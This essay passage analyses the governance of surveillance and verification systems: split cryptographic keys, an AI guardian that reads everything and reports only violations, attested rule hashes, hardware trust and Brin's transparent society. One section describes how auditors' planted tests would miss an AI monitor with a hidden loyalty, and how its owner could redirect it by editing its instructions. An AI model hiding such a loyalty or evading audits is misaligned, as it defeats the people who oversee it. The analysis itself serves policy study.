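Flow governance often means that several people have to agree before anyone can read the data or change the rules. Cryptographers can enforce this by splitting a key. Suppose the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each of five keyholders gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three keyholders can combine their points to draw the parabola and find the key, but with only two points the key could still be anything.

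Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. Misuse requires at least three corrupt keyholders, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent

If each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of misusing the key, splitting it among five holders and requiring three to agree makes misuse about 12 times less likely than giving it to one. Requiring all five to agree would cut the risk to 0.001 percent, but any one of them could then block the system in an emergency. If each also had a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, a system that required all five would fail 41 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for one that required three.

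The result depends heavily on the keyholders being independent. A coup that controls all five removes the protection completely. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a coup, the total risk of misuse roughly doubles, to 1.8 percent, and adding more keyholders in the same capital would not reduce the risk from a coup. Keyholders in rival countries would be much harder to capture together. The risk also accumulates over time. Even without a coup, if five new keyholders take over every five years, the chance that some group misuses the key within a century is about 16 percent.

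Splitting the key also can't undo a disclosure. Once three keyholders have unlocked a file and somebody has copied it, anyone with the copy can read or share it without their permission.

### An AI that reads everything and reports only violations

An AI guardian could apply the same principle to a whole population. It would read every message and watch every camera feed, as in Bostrom's panopticon, but no human would see any of it unless the AI found someone building a forbidden weapon. People might mind this much less than being watched by humans. The AI could also forget what it had read, which a human officer can't do on command.

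This would give people a lot of input privacy, but output privacy is harder to protect. A yes or no about each of 8 billion people fits in one gigabyte, which is enough to list every supporter of an opposition party. Limiting the number of reports would not help much. At a rate taken from Caplan's account of the later Soviet Union, about 86,000 arrests a year could keep the whole world afraid, and that would take only about 240 reports a day.

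People outside the system would also have trouble checking that the AI forgets. The dispute over zero data retention in *AI 2040* concerned a similar unenforceable promise. Auditors could plant fake plots to see whether the AI reports them, and fake dissidents to see whether it leaves them alone. These tests would catch a badly designed filter, but not one with a hidden loyalty.

### Who controls the question

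Trask and colleagues warn that somebody could analyse perfectly encrypted data about people's online activity and still use the results to manipulate them. It therefore matters who decides what a monitoring system looks for, and how easily they can change it.

The warhead check is the hardest to misuse, because the apparatus can only show whether two objects match. SecureDNA checks orders against a whole list of hazards. Customers can't read the list, so whoever maintains it could add a harmless sequence to obstruct a competitor, though this would harm only people who order DNA. In the AI schemes, each state could inspect the other's test programs before they run. The AI that reads everything is the easiest to redirect, because its owner might need to change only one sentence of its instructions.

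If the operators of a monitoring system publish a hash of its rules and the hardware reports which rules it is running, outsiders can detect a secret change. They can't see what changed unless the operators also publish the rules themselves, and publishing rules about weapons might spread dangerous knowledge. A hash also doesn't stop a government from changing the rules openly.

These designs work only if the hardware does what its builders say. The 2016 warhead experiment used detectors with no electronics, which left very little to hack. Advanced AI chips are far more complex, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished one without destroying it. Taps are simpler, but one could contain a hidden transmitter, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same open design and dismantle random samples. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI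 disclosed in December 2026 showed that the cryptography may fail too, so engineers need a way to replace it.

Hidden sites are the most serious gap. The warhead check can't find a hidden bomb, SecureDNA can't screen an order placed elsewhere, and taps can't reveal an undeclared data centre. Harack and colleagues describe the same problem with records, since a state that opens one set of files may keep another secret. The AI that reads everything would leave the smallest gap because it doesn't depend on anyone declaring a site, but it would also do the most harm in the wrong hands.

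### Watching the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin proposed a different remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and thought privacy rules would mostly protect the powerful. He compared two imaginary cities full of cameras, one where the pictures go only to the police and one where any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. He preferred the second because officials there could not abuse people unseen.

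Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't produce equal power. A policeman who sees your identity card can arrest you, but you can do very little with his badge number. Brin's city would also help stalkers, and its viewers, like Bostrom's citizen jurors, could learn how to build a weapon from what they see.

A narrower version would make only the watchers' conduct public. Estonia already lets citizens see which officials have viewed many of their government records, so if a policeman looks up a former girlfriend, she can find out. The operators of a monitoring system could similarly publish how many searches they made, who approved them and how many uncovered a real violation. Outsiders learned of the Virginia police's immigration searches from such logs, but only after the searches had taken place. Exposure also restrains a government only while courts, voters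 or journalists can still make it stop.
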